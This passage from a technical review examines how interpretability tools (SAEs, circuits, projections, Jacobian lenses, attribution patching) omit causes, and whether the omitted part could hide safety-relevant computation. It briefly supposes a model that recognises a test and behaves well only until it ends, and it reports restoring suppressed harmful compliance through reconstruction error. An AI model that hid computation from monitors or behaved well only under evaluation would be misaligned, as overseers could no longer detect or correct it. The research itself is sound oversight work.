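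The experiment mainly tested whether simpler representations mean smaller circuits. Elimadi compared this model with one trained adversarially on the same text, with inputs altered slightly to make the model's predictions worse. Both models solved over 99% of the IOI problems. The adversarially trained model was easier for an SAE to reconstruct, and 26% fewer SAE features were active at the relevant words. Yet its circuit was larger at 70% faithfulness (1,000 connections versus 512) and the same size at 85%. It was smaller only at high faithfulness, with 1,000 connections versus 4,000 at 90% and 2,000 versus 16,000 at 95%.

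The advantage at high faithfulness also appeared with other strengths of adversarial training and with a second training corpus, but the experiment covers one small model and one main task. The results suggest that a developer cannot infer from good SAE statistics how much a small circuit omits.

Backup components cause another kind of omission. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, deleting one changes nothing, so a method that scores each separately will discard both. A method that deletes components one after another will keep whichever of the two it tests last, so its circuit will show only one of the model's two routes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Removing one component at a time can therefore understate what each contributes.

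### Projections on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed that a low-rank simplification can match a model on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket. The trained models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting than any in training.

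The researchers then simplified the second attention layer. This layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences, applied SVD, and ran the model with only the leading directions. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the full model on arrangements seen in training, but it made considerably more mistakes than the full model on new ones. Even with eight directions, it failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the full model often succeeded.

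The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. This was enough for easy sequences, but the full model also relied on finer distinctions in weaker directions. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the model could do, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety assessment.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how many of the model's correct predictions survived. More survived on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap came from a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the file. With that head reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages.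 Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

These were small models, but the errors were systematic. The gaps were larger when a prediction required precise copying or bracket matching than when local context was enough.

### Does safety have its own directions?

Low-rank tools would be safer if everything relevant to safety lay in a few separate directions, because a developer could keep those and discard the rest. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

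The researchers started with the models' weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to get the change from safety training, then used SVD to find that change's leading directions, which they treated as a candidate safety subspace. Next, they trained the safe model further on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, and removed the part of the new weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, whereas removing a subspace specific to safety should have reduced harmfulness and left most of the maths gain intact. Removing the candidate subspace reduced maths accuracy more sharply than removing random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

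They also compared activations on one set of maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts per set. For each set, they found the directions that accounted for most of the activations' size, then measured how much these directions overlapped between sets. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with the maths set than with the other harmful set.

The activation test by Ponkshe and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable in these models. Two sets of prompts can share all their leading directions and still differ along a minor one, which a probe could find. The result is a reason to distrust projections that keep only the leading directions, because safe, harmful and unrelated behaviour all use those directions.

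### One linear map for every context

Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into components. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, makes a different approximation by replacing all the layers after a chosen point with a single linear map. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the lens to identify which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

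A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it records how much each coordinate of the model's final activation would change after a tiny change to each coordinate of an earlier one. The slopes depend on the context, so the lens averages them over many token positions in 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t.

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the activation, and t′ is the position where the effect appears. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J(ℓ) and applies the model's usual final step, which gives a ranked list of words.

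The lens averages slopes across contexts because slopes from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is doing in that prompt. But if J_c is the matrix for a particular context, the averaged lens misses (J_c − J(ℓ))h, in addition to any curvature. Suppose moving along some direction raises the score of "stop" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average slope is zero, so the lens shows no link to "stop", although the direction affects the word's score in every context.

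A model can also use information that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for a continuation in the past tense. When asked only what word came next, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words for the passage. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

The lens describes only a small part of an activation well. Sums of a few lens directions, typically at most 25, never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. In the vectors for individual concepts, the share was 6–7%. Yet this small part largely determined what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers then tried to replace its choice with another. Using only the lens part of the concept vectors put the new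 item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder.

With the lens part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This somewhat weakens the worry about hidden computation, since dangerous plans presumably require complex reasoning.

Some of the lens's errors come from how it computes the average. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, but *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that there is something there to read. The paper's revised calculation limits the errors that build up as slopes pass backwards through many layers. On the word "Verona", the revised lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the original ranked it below 1,000th. The revision did not help in the smallest models.

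The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) adopts this change and also corrects the averaging. The original lens gives every position equal weight, so a few positions with very noisy slopes can corrupt the result. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But it is still one linear map per layer, so it averages away differences between the contexts it keeps. The map also no longer reflects how the model uses activations in the discarded clusters.

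### What a better dataset can fix

Better data would fix some of these failures. A researcher who knows that the IOI circuit fails on romantic gifts can add more examples of them and search for the circuit again. Friedman and colleagues expect that including deeper nesting in the data would improve some of their simplifications, but note that more varied data may not preserve features that account for little of the variance.

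Testing a circuit on more samples from the same distribution gives only limited assurance about its error. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to bound that error. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability and a margin of 0.05 percentage points takes 31,236 samples. Even that bound does not limit the error on the remaining 0.1% of inputs, and it applies only to the distribution the samples came from. The IOI dataset contains only eight objects, including a ring, a bone and a snack. No number of samples from it would show how the circuit behaves on a prompt in which somebody gives away an atomic bomb, an example uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give.

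Neuroscience has had the same problem. Friedman and colleagues recount that early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have revealed what they do. Researchers discovered this only after they tried a different kind of image.

Simplifying a model without using data can also fail. In the bracket experiments, one such simplification made each token direct all its attention to its best match. It was faithful on new arrangements of brackets, but on deeper nesting it was more accurate than the real model, so it failed to reproduce some of the model's errors.

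Optimization can find rare failures that random sampling misses. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso raise this possibility for circuits but call it speculation. They suggest using the worst inputs, not just the average, when searching for a circuit. This should help with failures that the search can reach, but someone still has to define which inputs to search.

Developers can measure how much the simplification discards from inputs that nobody thought to include in the sample. With a low-rank projection, this means computing ‖x − Px‖ for each new activation x. A large value would be a warning that the input is unlike the sample used to choose the projection. A small value would be less reassuring, because even a small discarded part can affect the model's output.

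## Why attribution methods miss causes

Before researchers can prune a model to a circuit, they have to find out which components matter. Attribution methods estimate this with little compute, and researchers rarely examine a component further if its estimate is near zero.

### From exact effects to slopes

The exact method is activation patching, the replacement experiment that researchers also use to find circuits. It takes one run per component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, reads a single 1,024-token prompt.

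Attribution patching, which includes the edge attribution patching described earlier, instead multiplies each slope by the change in activation. This first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the old and new activations.

Suppose the output is min(x, 1), the smaller of x and 1, and x is currently 5. The slope there is 0 because small changes to x don't change the output. The estimated effect of setting x to 0 is the slope times the change in x, or 0 × (0 − 5) = 0, but the output falls from 1 to 0. This failure is called saturation. The estimate can also be too large. If x starts at 0 and changes to 5, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 5, but the output rises by only 1.

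Attribution methods can also miss a component when its direct effect on the output is mostly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If a gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90% too low.

Overestimates do less harm than underestimates because researchers can check the highest-ranked components with exact patching and drop the false positives. To find every false negative, they would have to exactly patch every component, so the approximation would no longer save any computation.

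### Two corrections and a bound

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the false negatives were attention queries and keys. The softmax function turns the match scores between queries and keys into attention weights that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, softmax is almost flat, much as min(x, 1) is flat at x = 5.

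The improved method, AtP\*, makes two corrections. The first recomputes the attention weights exactly with the altered query or key, and uses slopes only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs. On a prompt about which country a city is in, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components in the largest model.

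The second correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, makes a new estimate each time, and combines the results:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|,

where L is the number of layers and the sum runs over all of them. In the cancellation example, suppose the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.1. The score is 13.4/35, or about 0.38. This is still below the true effect of 1, but it is almost four times the original estimate and may be enough to earn the component an exact check.

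GradDrop requires an extra backward pass for every layer. It also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for analysing a single prompt.

Neither correction guarantees that nothing important is missing, so Kramár and colleagues also devised a way to bound the largest missed effect:

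1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
2. Pick a random subset of all components, including each with probability p, patch the whole subset at once, and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
4. Use a statistical test to find the smallest threshold θ for which the data rule out, at a chosen confidence level, that any component outside the top group has an effect of θ or more.

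The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ". Every run provides evidence about all the components, so this takes much less compute than patching them one by one.

The bound assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive. If components interact, the estimate for each one is off by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. The bound also covers only individual effects, so θ could be tiny even when the output depends on a pair of components that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

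Averaging over prompts can hide rare causes here too. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they responded to a particular name. Such a component would rank low even if its average effect were estimated perfectly.

### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues tested whether their method ranks components correctly, not whether it gets the size of each effect right. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in effect sizes for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a share of the range of exact effects. Ordinary attribution patching had errors of 7% to 69%. The errors were largest on factual recall, at 42–69%, compared with 15–22% on the IOI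 task.

Most of the error came from later layers' response to the change. Along the direction of the change, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term that takes the rest of the network into account:

corrected effect = first-order estimate + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is a matrix that records how the slopes themselves change. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and apply the formula to each. Some of the results were:

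| Model and task | First-order error | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well for IOI in two of these models. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps barely helped.

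When a function saturates, more detail about the starting point may not be enough. At x = 5, min(x, 1) has no slope and no curvature, so the second-order term is also 0. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the slope along the path from the old value to the new one. On the path from 5 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first four-fifths and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/5. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives the correct answer, −1. But the method needs many backward runs. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying it separately to each attention head, with ten steps, would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

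A second-order term that is large compared with the first-order estimate also serves as a warning that the estimate is probably unreliable. In Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold for this warning caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, although only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. In GPT-2, the warning flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching.

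Misses like this were uncommon in that test, since attribution patching still found 95% of the 20 most important heads. Inaccurate numbers may be enough for a researcher who only needs a rough list of components, but a developer who wants to rule out a particular cause needs more accurate ones.

Correcting one head takes two backward runs, while measuring it exactly takes one forward run. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) therefore measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. This works because the errors have a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on others. Within a single prompt, many components' errors also had the same sign.

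For a single prompt, the method measures a sample of components with both high and low estimates. It shifts the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error and uses the remaining measurements on the components with the highest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma 2 9B, the error was 17–26% lower than when the researchers used the same computing time to check only the highest estimates.

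The sample has to be representative. Calculating the shift from the components with the highest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of them, probably because the sample was biased.

These recurring errors support the first premise, that interpretability tools discard something systematic. They also make the tools easier to repair, if someone measures the right components.

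Another approach changes the backward run itself. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary slopes with coefficients that treat attention weights and the scaling in layer normalisation as constants. On IOI in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between estimated and exact effects of MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Like Circuit Tracer, the method ignores any effect a component has by changing which tokens the model attends to.

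Better estimates matter most when a circuit has to be small. *EAP-GP* (2025) compares its method, which is designed to avoid saturation, with ordinary edge attribution patching on the task of naming a country's capital. With 0.8% of the model's connections, the circuits had a faithfulness of 83% and 44%, respectively. With 3.2% of the connections, the figures were 94% and 87%. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, reports that edge attribution patching did not produce reasonably faithful circuits in early tests, so the researchers used exact patching.

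### When exact measurements also miss causes

Exact patching usually changes one component at a time, so it also misses causes that have a backup. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is the weighted sum, 1. If researchers remove the first token's score, softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. The same happens if they remove only the second token's score. If they remove both, the output falls to 0.

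The gradient misses this cause as well. Its slope for the score of token j is

s_j × Σ s_k(g_j − g_k),

where s_j and s_k are attention weights, g_j and g_k are the output's sensitivities to those weights, and the sum runs over the other tokens. If all the tokens with substantial weight matter equally, the differences are zero and the slope nearly vanishes. Edin and colleagues found this kind of self-repair in every language model they tested.

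Their remedy flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so that tokens with different information contribute more. Combined with two other changes, this produced the best results at the time on a standard circuit-finding benchmark. But Zhang and Wang found the method less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Wang measured the effect of changing one component, while the method estimates the effect of changing several together.

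Patching components in pairs would reveal some redundant causes, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

Exact effects also vary between inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI and found large differences between inputs from the same dataset. Gradient estimates added noise. Small changes to the data or the method's settings led to very different circuits, so a single circuit diagram can make the findings look more certain than they are.

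### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Integrated gradients gave the right answer in the saturation example, but the same method can fail completely on a different question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution reveals how a model's output responds when one input feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

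- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the example and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image.
- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

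The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question, and that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Let specificity be the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest chance among all models with the second. Then

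specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

Attribution methods can miss causes even when a model has only one feature. Suppose three models all output 0 at both the baseline x = 0 and the example x = 5. Near x = 5, the first model's output rises with x, the second's falls and the third's is flat. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(5) − f(0), which is 0 for all three models, so it can't distinguish them. The attribution correctly gives the effect of changing x from 5 to 0, but not the effect of small changes around 5.

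The theorem concerns the worst case over a family of models, so attribution methods could in principle do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the example, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

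Despite the theorem, the plain gradient is reliable if the change is small enough, and all the methods work for linear models. Researchers can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one example, they test whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms.

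Attribution patching falls outside the theorem because its estimates are not complete. In the saturation example, they add up to 0 while the output changes by 1. Exact patching is closer to the repeated runs that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose a method that fits the question, but it does not show that attribution is useless for language models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated group, so a ranking that is faithful to one model may be wrong for another. A developer who retrains a model would therefore need to recheck its attributions, even if its accuracy has not changed.

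### Altered explanations and language models

Earlier research showed that people can change a model's explanations without much effect on its predictions. Heo and colleagues (2019) showed this for the heatmaps that mark important pixels in an image. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a discriminatory classifier can have explanations that point to harmless features. Anders and colleagues proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that, under a mild assumption, someone can alter a model so that its gradient explanations closely match almost any target without changing its outputs on the data.

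Later work has shown that a model's explanations can mislead even when nobody has altered the model. Bilodeau and colleagues showed this in ordinary networks, and attribution patching makes large errors in ordinary language models. Researchers can now measure these errors by comparing the estimates with the results of exact patching. This check would expose a component that has a near-zero slope but a large effect of its own, but it would miss one with a redundant backup.

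The image and tabular results prove that an explanation can misrepresent a model's behaviour. They are weak evidence that training would cause this without anyone intending it, because people deliberately changed the models in the early demonstrations. Saturation and redundancy arise in language models without deliberate changes, so a safety-relevant component could have a near-zero attribution by accident. None of the language-model experiments described here trained a model against an attribution score, so they do not show whether optimization pressure makes such misleading attributions more common.

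## Can the discarded part carry safety-relevant computation?

SAEs, circuits, projections and attribution estimates all systematically leave something out. How much this matters for safety depends on what the discarded part can do. It might contain information that a researcher could read, and the model might also use that information. Or the model might run an entire safety-relevant computation there, such as recognising a test, working out what the testers want to see and deciding to behave well until the test ends.

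Different claims about the discarded part need different evidence. If a probe can tell from an SAE's reconstruction error alone that a prompt is harmful, that information is readable from the error. If the model stops refusing harmful prompts once researchers delete the error, the model was using it. To show that a whole computation runs in the error, they would have to find its intermediate steps there and show that later steps depend on earlier ones.

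### Reading the reconstruction error

The simplest way to test whether the error contains readable information is to train a detector on it alone. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) does this to study a privacy question, whether developers used a particular document to fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of texts). The researchers split each activation into its SAE reconstruction and its reconstruction error, then trained separate detectors on the two parts.

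In Pythia models, detecting whether the model had seen a document before was harder from the SAE's reconstruction alone, and much of the lost signal was in the reconstruction error. Detection also worked better from the error than from the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families. Text length, vocabulary, activation size and chance did not explain the pattern. The result fits Dorrell's theory, in which weak concepts that vary independently of the dictionary are the easiest to leave out. Having seen a document before probably leaves only a faint trace, so using a feature to represent it would do little to improve an SAE's reconstruction.

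The part that an SAE keeps can also contain traces of fine-tuning. *CANARY* (2026) describes a detector that uses SAE features to tell whether a model's fine-tuning data included harmful examples. It detected contamination of just 1% perfectly across four model architectures, with no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. This task is easier in one respect than detecting a single remembered document, because harmful examples can change a model's behaviour in a consistent direction.

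Harmful intent is closer to what a safety monitor has to detect. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect it in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some harmful test prompts were disguised in ways that did not appear in the training prompts. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as prompts that only asked for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

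The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They compared ordinary linear probes on the full activation with linear probes on SAE reconstructions:

| | Training prompts | New prompts, same sources | New sources and disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
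| AUROC with the full activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with a general-purpose SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on general-purpose reconstructions ranked about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on full activations. A developer who tested only prompts similar to the training data would have seen almost no loss in performance.

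Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. The evidence is less direct than in the membership study, because these figures come from probes on reconstructions and full activations, not on the error itself. The reconstruction could instead preserve the signal but weaken it, so the probe relies more on accidental patterns in the training prompts. That would also produce good scores on familiar prompts and worse ones elsewhere.

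No single SAE feature was enough for a probe to fit the training prompts. Probes using about 20 features did fit them, but their performance dropped on unfamiliar prompts, and fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. The researchers had expected these probes to generalize better than the ordinary one, since a probe built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

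Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. Its features may also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. They add that the comparison slightly favoured ordinary probes, because they had used SAE features to clean the data. Through one feature, they had found that only the harmless examples contained questions, a shortcut that an ordinary probe would probably have learned without that cleaning.

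*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly reports that adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve on the standard methods alone. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can't contain more information about a prompt than the activation does. SAEs could help only by making that information easier to find, and in these experiments they mostly did not.

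Encouragingly for monitoring, the ordinary probe found harmful intent almost perfectly, even though the SAE's output was missing some of the information about it.

### What a missing feature means

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, warns against concluding that a model has no internal signal for lying because an auditor finds no feature for it in a dictionary. The study is about refusing questions the model can't answer, which may work differently from refusing dangerous requests.

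Kazei gave small models 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave confident wrong answers to the other 402. For the questions it didn't answer correctly, a probe on the activation just before the first word of the answer could often predict whether the model would refuse or make something up. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone. In a small Gemma 2 model, the gap was 16.3 points. The activation therefore contains information about the coming response that is not obvious from the question.

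Kazei then searched an SAE with 32,768 features for the same distinction. One feature was active on every refusal and corresponded to the word "as", which opens phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". It was also active on 49% of the wrong answers. Kazei found no comparable feature for made-up answers, and the most relevant features tracked topic or phrasing.

The missing feature has at least two possible explanations. The SAE explained only about half the variance in these activations, so a signal for made-up answers could be in the reconstruction error. There may also be no such signal. Kazei favours the view that this model attempts an answer by default and produces a made-up one when the fact is missing. Searching the dictionary cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the feature would be absent in either case.

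Missing features may also be common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, and researchers can't run the same check on a real model because they don't know its true features.

### Does the model use the information?

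A probe can read information that has little effect on the model. Kazei trained probes to separate refusals from wrong answers on two versions of the same activation, one before the model's final normalisation and one after it. The probes were equally accurate, but moving the activation along the first probe's direction had only half as much effect on whether the model began to refuse as moving it along the second's.

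The docstring and bracket experiments showed that models use what circuits and low-rank projections discard. Engels and colleagues showed that SAE errors contribute to next-word predictions. None of these tests involved deception, refusal of dangerous requests or other safety-relevant behaviour.

In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that behaviour suppressed through SAE features, including compliance with harmful requests, could usually be restored while those features stayed near their set values. In the harmful-request tests, the reconstruction error mainly carried the restored behaviour.

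An experiment on image generators measures more directly what the error contributes. Concept erasure is an edit that stops a generator from drawing a chosen thing, such as a cat or a nude figure. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the activations of edited versions of Stable Diffusion would make them draw the erased concept again. The researchers derived the change from the SAE features of the unedited model.

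In one case, the erased concept was a cat. The researchers trained the most important of four SAEs for different lengths of time, so that it explained between 47% and 78% of the variance. They then compared three conditions. In the first column of results below, they replaced the activations with plain SAE reconstructions. In the other two, they also added the cat direction, either dropping or keeping the reconstruction error. The figures are the share of images in which a detector found a cat:

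| Variance explained | Reconstruction only | Cat direction, error dropped | Cat direction, error kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 20% | 36% | 77% |
| 58% | 20% | 59% | 84% |
| 66% | 16% | 84% | 88% |
| 74% | 21% | 95% | 82% |
| 78% | 34% | 70% | 89% |

With the weakest SAE, dropping the error cut the share of cats from 77% to 36%, so the error contained something the generator needed to draw a recognisable cat. This could have been ordinary visual content, such as outlines and textures, with no special connection to cats. When the error was kept, the results hardly depended on the quality of the SAE. Dropping the error did no harm with an SAE that explained 74% of the variance but did with one that explained 78%, so the harm did not decrease steadily as the SAEs improved.

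The edited model drew no cats on its own on these prompts, but cats reappeared in 16–34% of images when the researchers only replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. The SAEs were trained only on the unedited model, so the reconstruction error probably contained some of what the edit changed, and dropping it partly undid the edit. If the same happens in language models, a monitor that uses an SAE from before a safety edit could miss part of the edit's effect.

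This evidence comes from a single concept and one erasure method. In another test, plain reconstructions did not bring back Van Gogh's style. In a later experiment with new scenes and settings fixed in advance, the standard version of the method restored cats in only 7 of 48 images, so the exact percentages above may not generalise.

There is also evidence that the kept part often accounts for most of the effect on a model's behavior. In the *CANARY* experiments, suppressing a few features linked to contaminated training data reduced the rate of harmful responses from 70% to 10%. The remaining 10% could come from other features or from the error. Gurnee and colleagues found that the small part of a concept vector that their lens describes had far more influence on what Claude reported than the large remainder.

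Developers cannot tell from a tool's overall error rate which of these situations they are in. DeepMind's interpretability team makes this criticism of its own SAE research in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had reduced SAEs' approximation error without knowing how to interpret a lower but nonzero error, or how low it would have to be. Such errors are hard to interpret partly because an SAE can explain less variance yet preserve predictions better, as some of Poduval and colleagues' SAEs did.

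### How much computation could fit?

If a model did compute something in the discarded part, it could have a lot of room to do so. An activation with d coordinates has only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has vastly more that are nearly at right angles, which makes superposition possible. In the 2,048-dimensional activations of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, two random directions have a cosine of only about 0.02, where 0 would be an exact right angle.

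The cost is interference. If an activation h is the sum of features with strengths fᵢ along directions vᵢ of length one, then reading feature j gives

vⱼ · h = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. The first term is the correct answer and the rest is noise. With random directions and k other features of strength 1, the noise is typically about √(k/d). If d is 4,096 and k is 50, this comes to 0.11, small enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one. With 1,000 active features, it would be 0.49, and the two would be hard to distinguish. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

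A computation must combine features as well as store them, and each step can amplify the noise. Under the standard definition of approximate storage, given in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), every feature has a linear readout whose error stays below some ε on every input. Suppose a neuron computes whether two yes-or-no features are both present by adding their values, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with zero. If one feature is present and the other absent, the correct answer is 0. But if interference raises both readings by 0.1, the neuron computes 1.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.2. In a chain of such steps, the error doubles each time, to 0.4 and then 0.8, which is close to the value of 1 that means "yes".

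In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how a network can get around this. They first constructed a single layer that checks every pair among m features with roughly m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, about 100 neurons would check almost 500,000 pairs. They then alternated such layers with error-correction layers, which clean up noise before it builds up. The resulting network of width d can imitate a sparse yes-or-no circuit of width about d^1.5, which is about 262,000 when d is 4,096.

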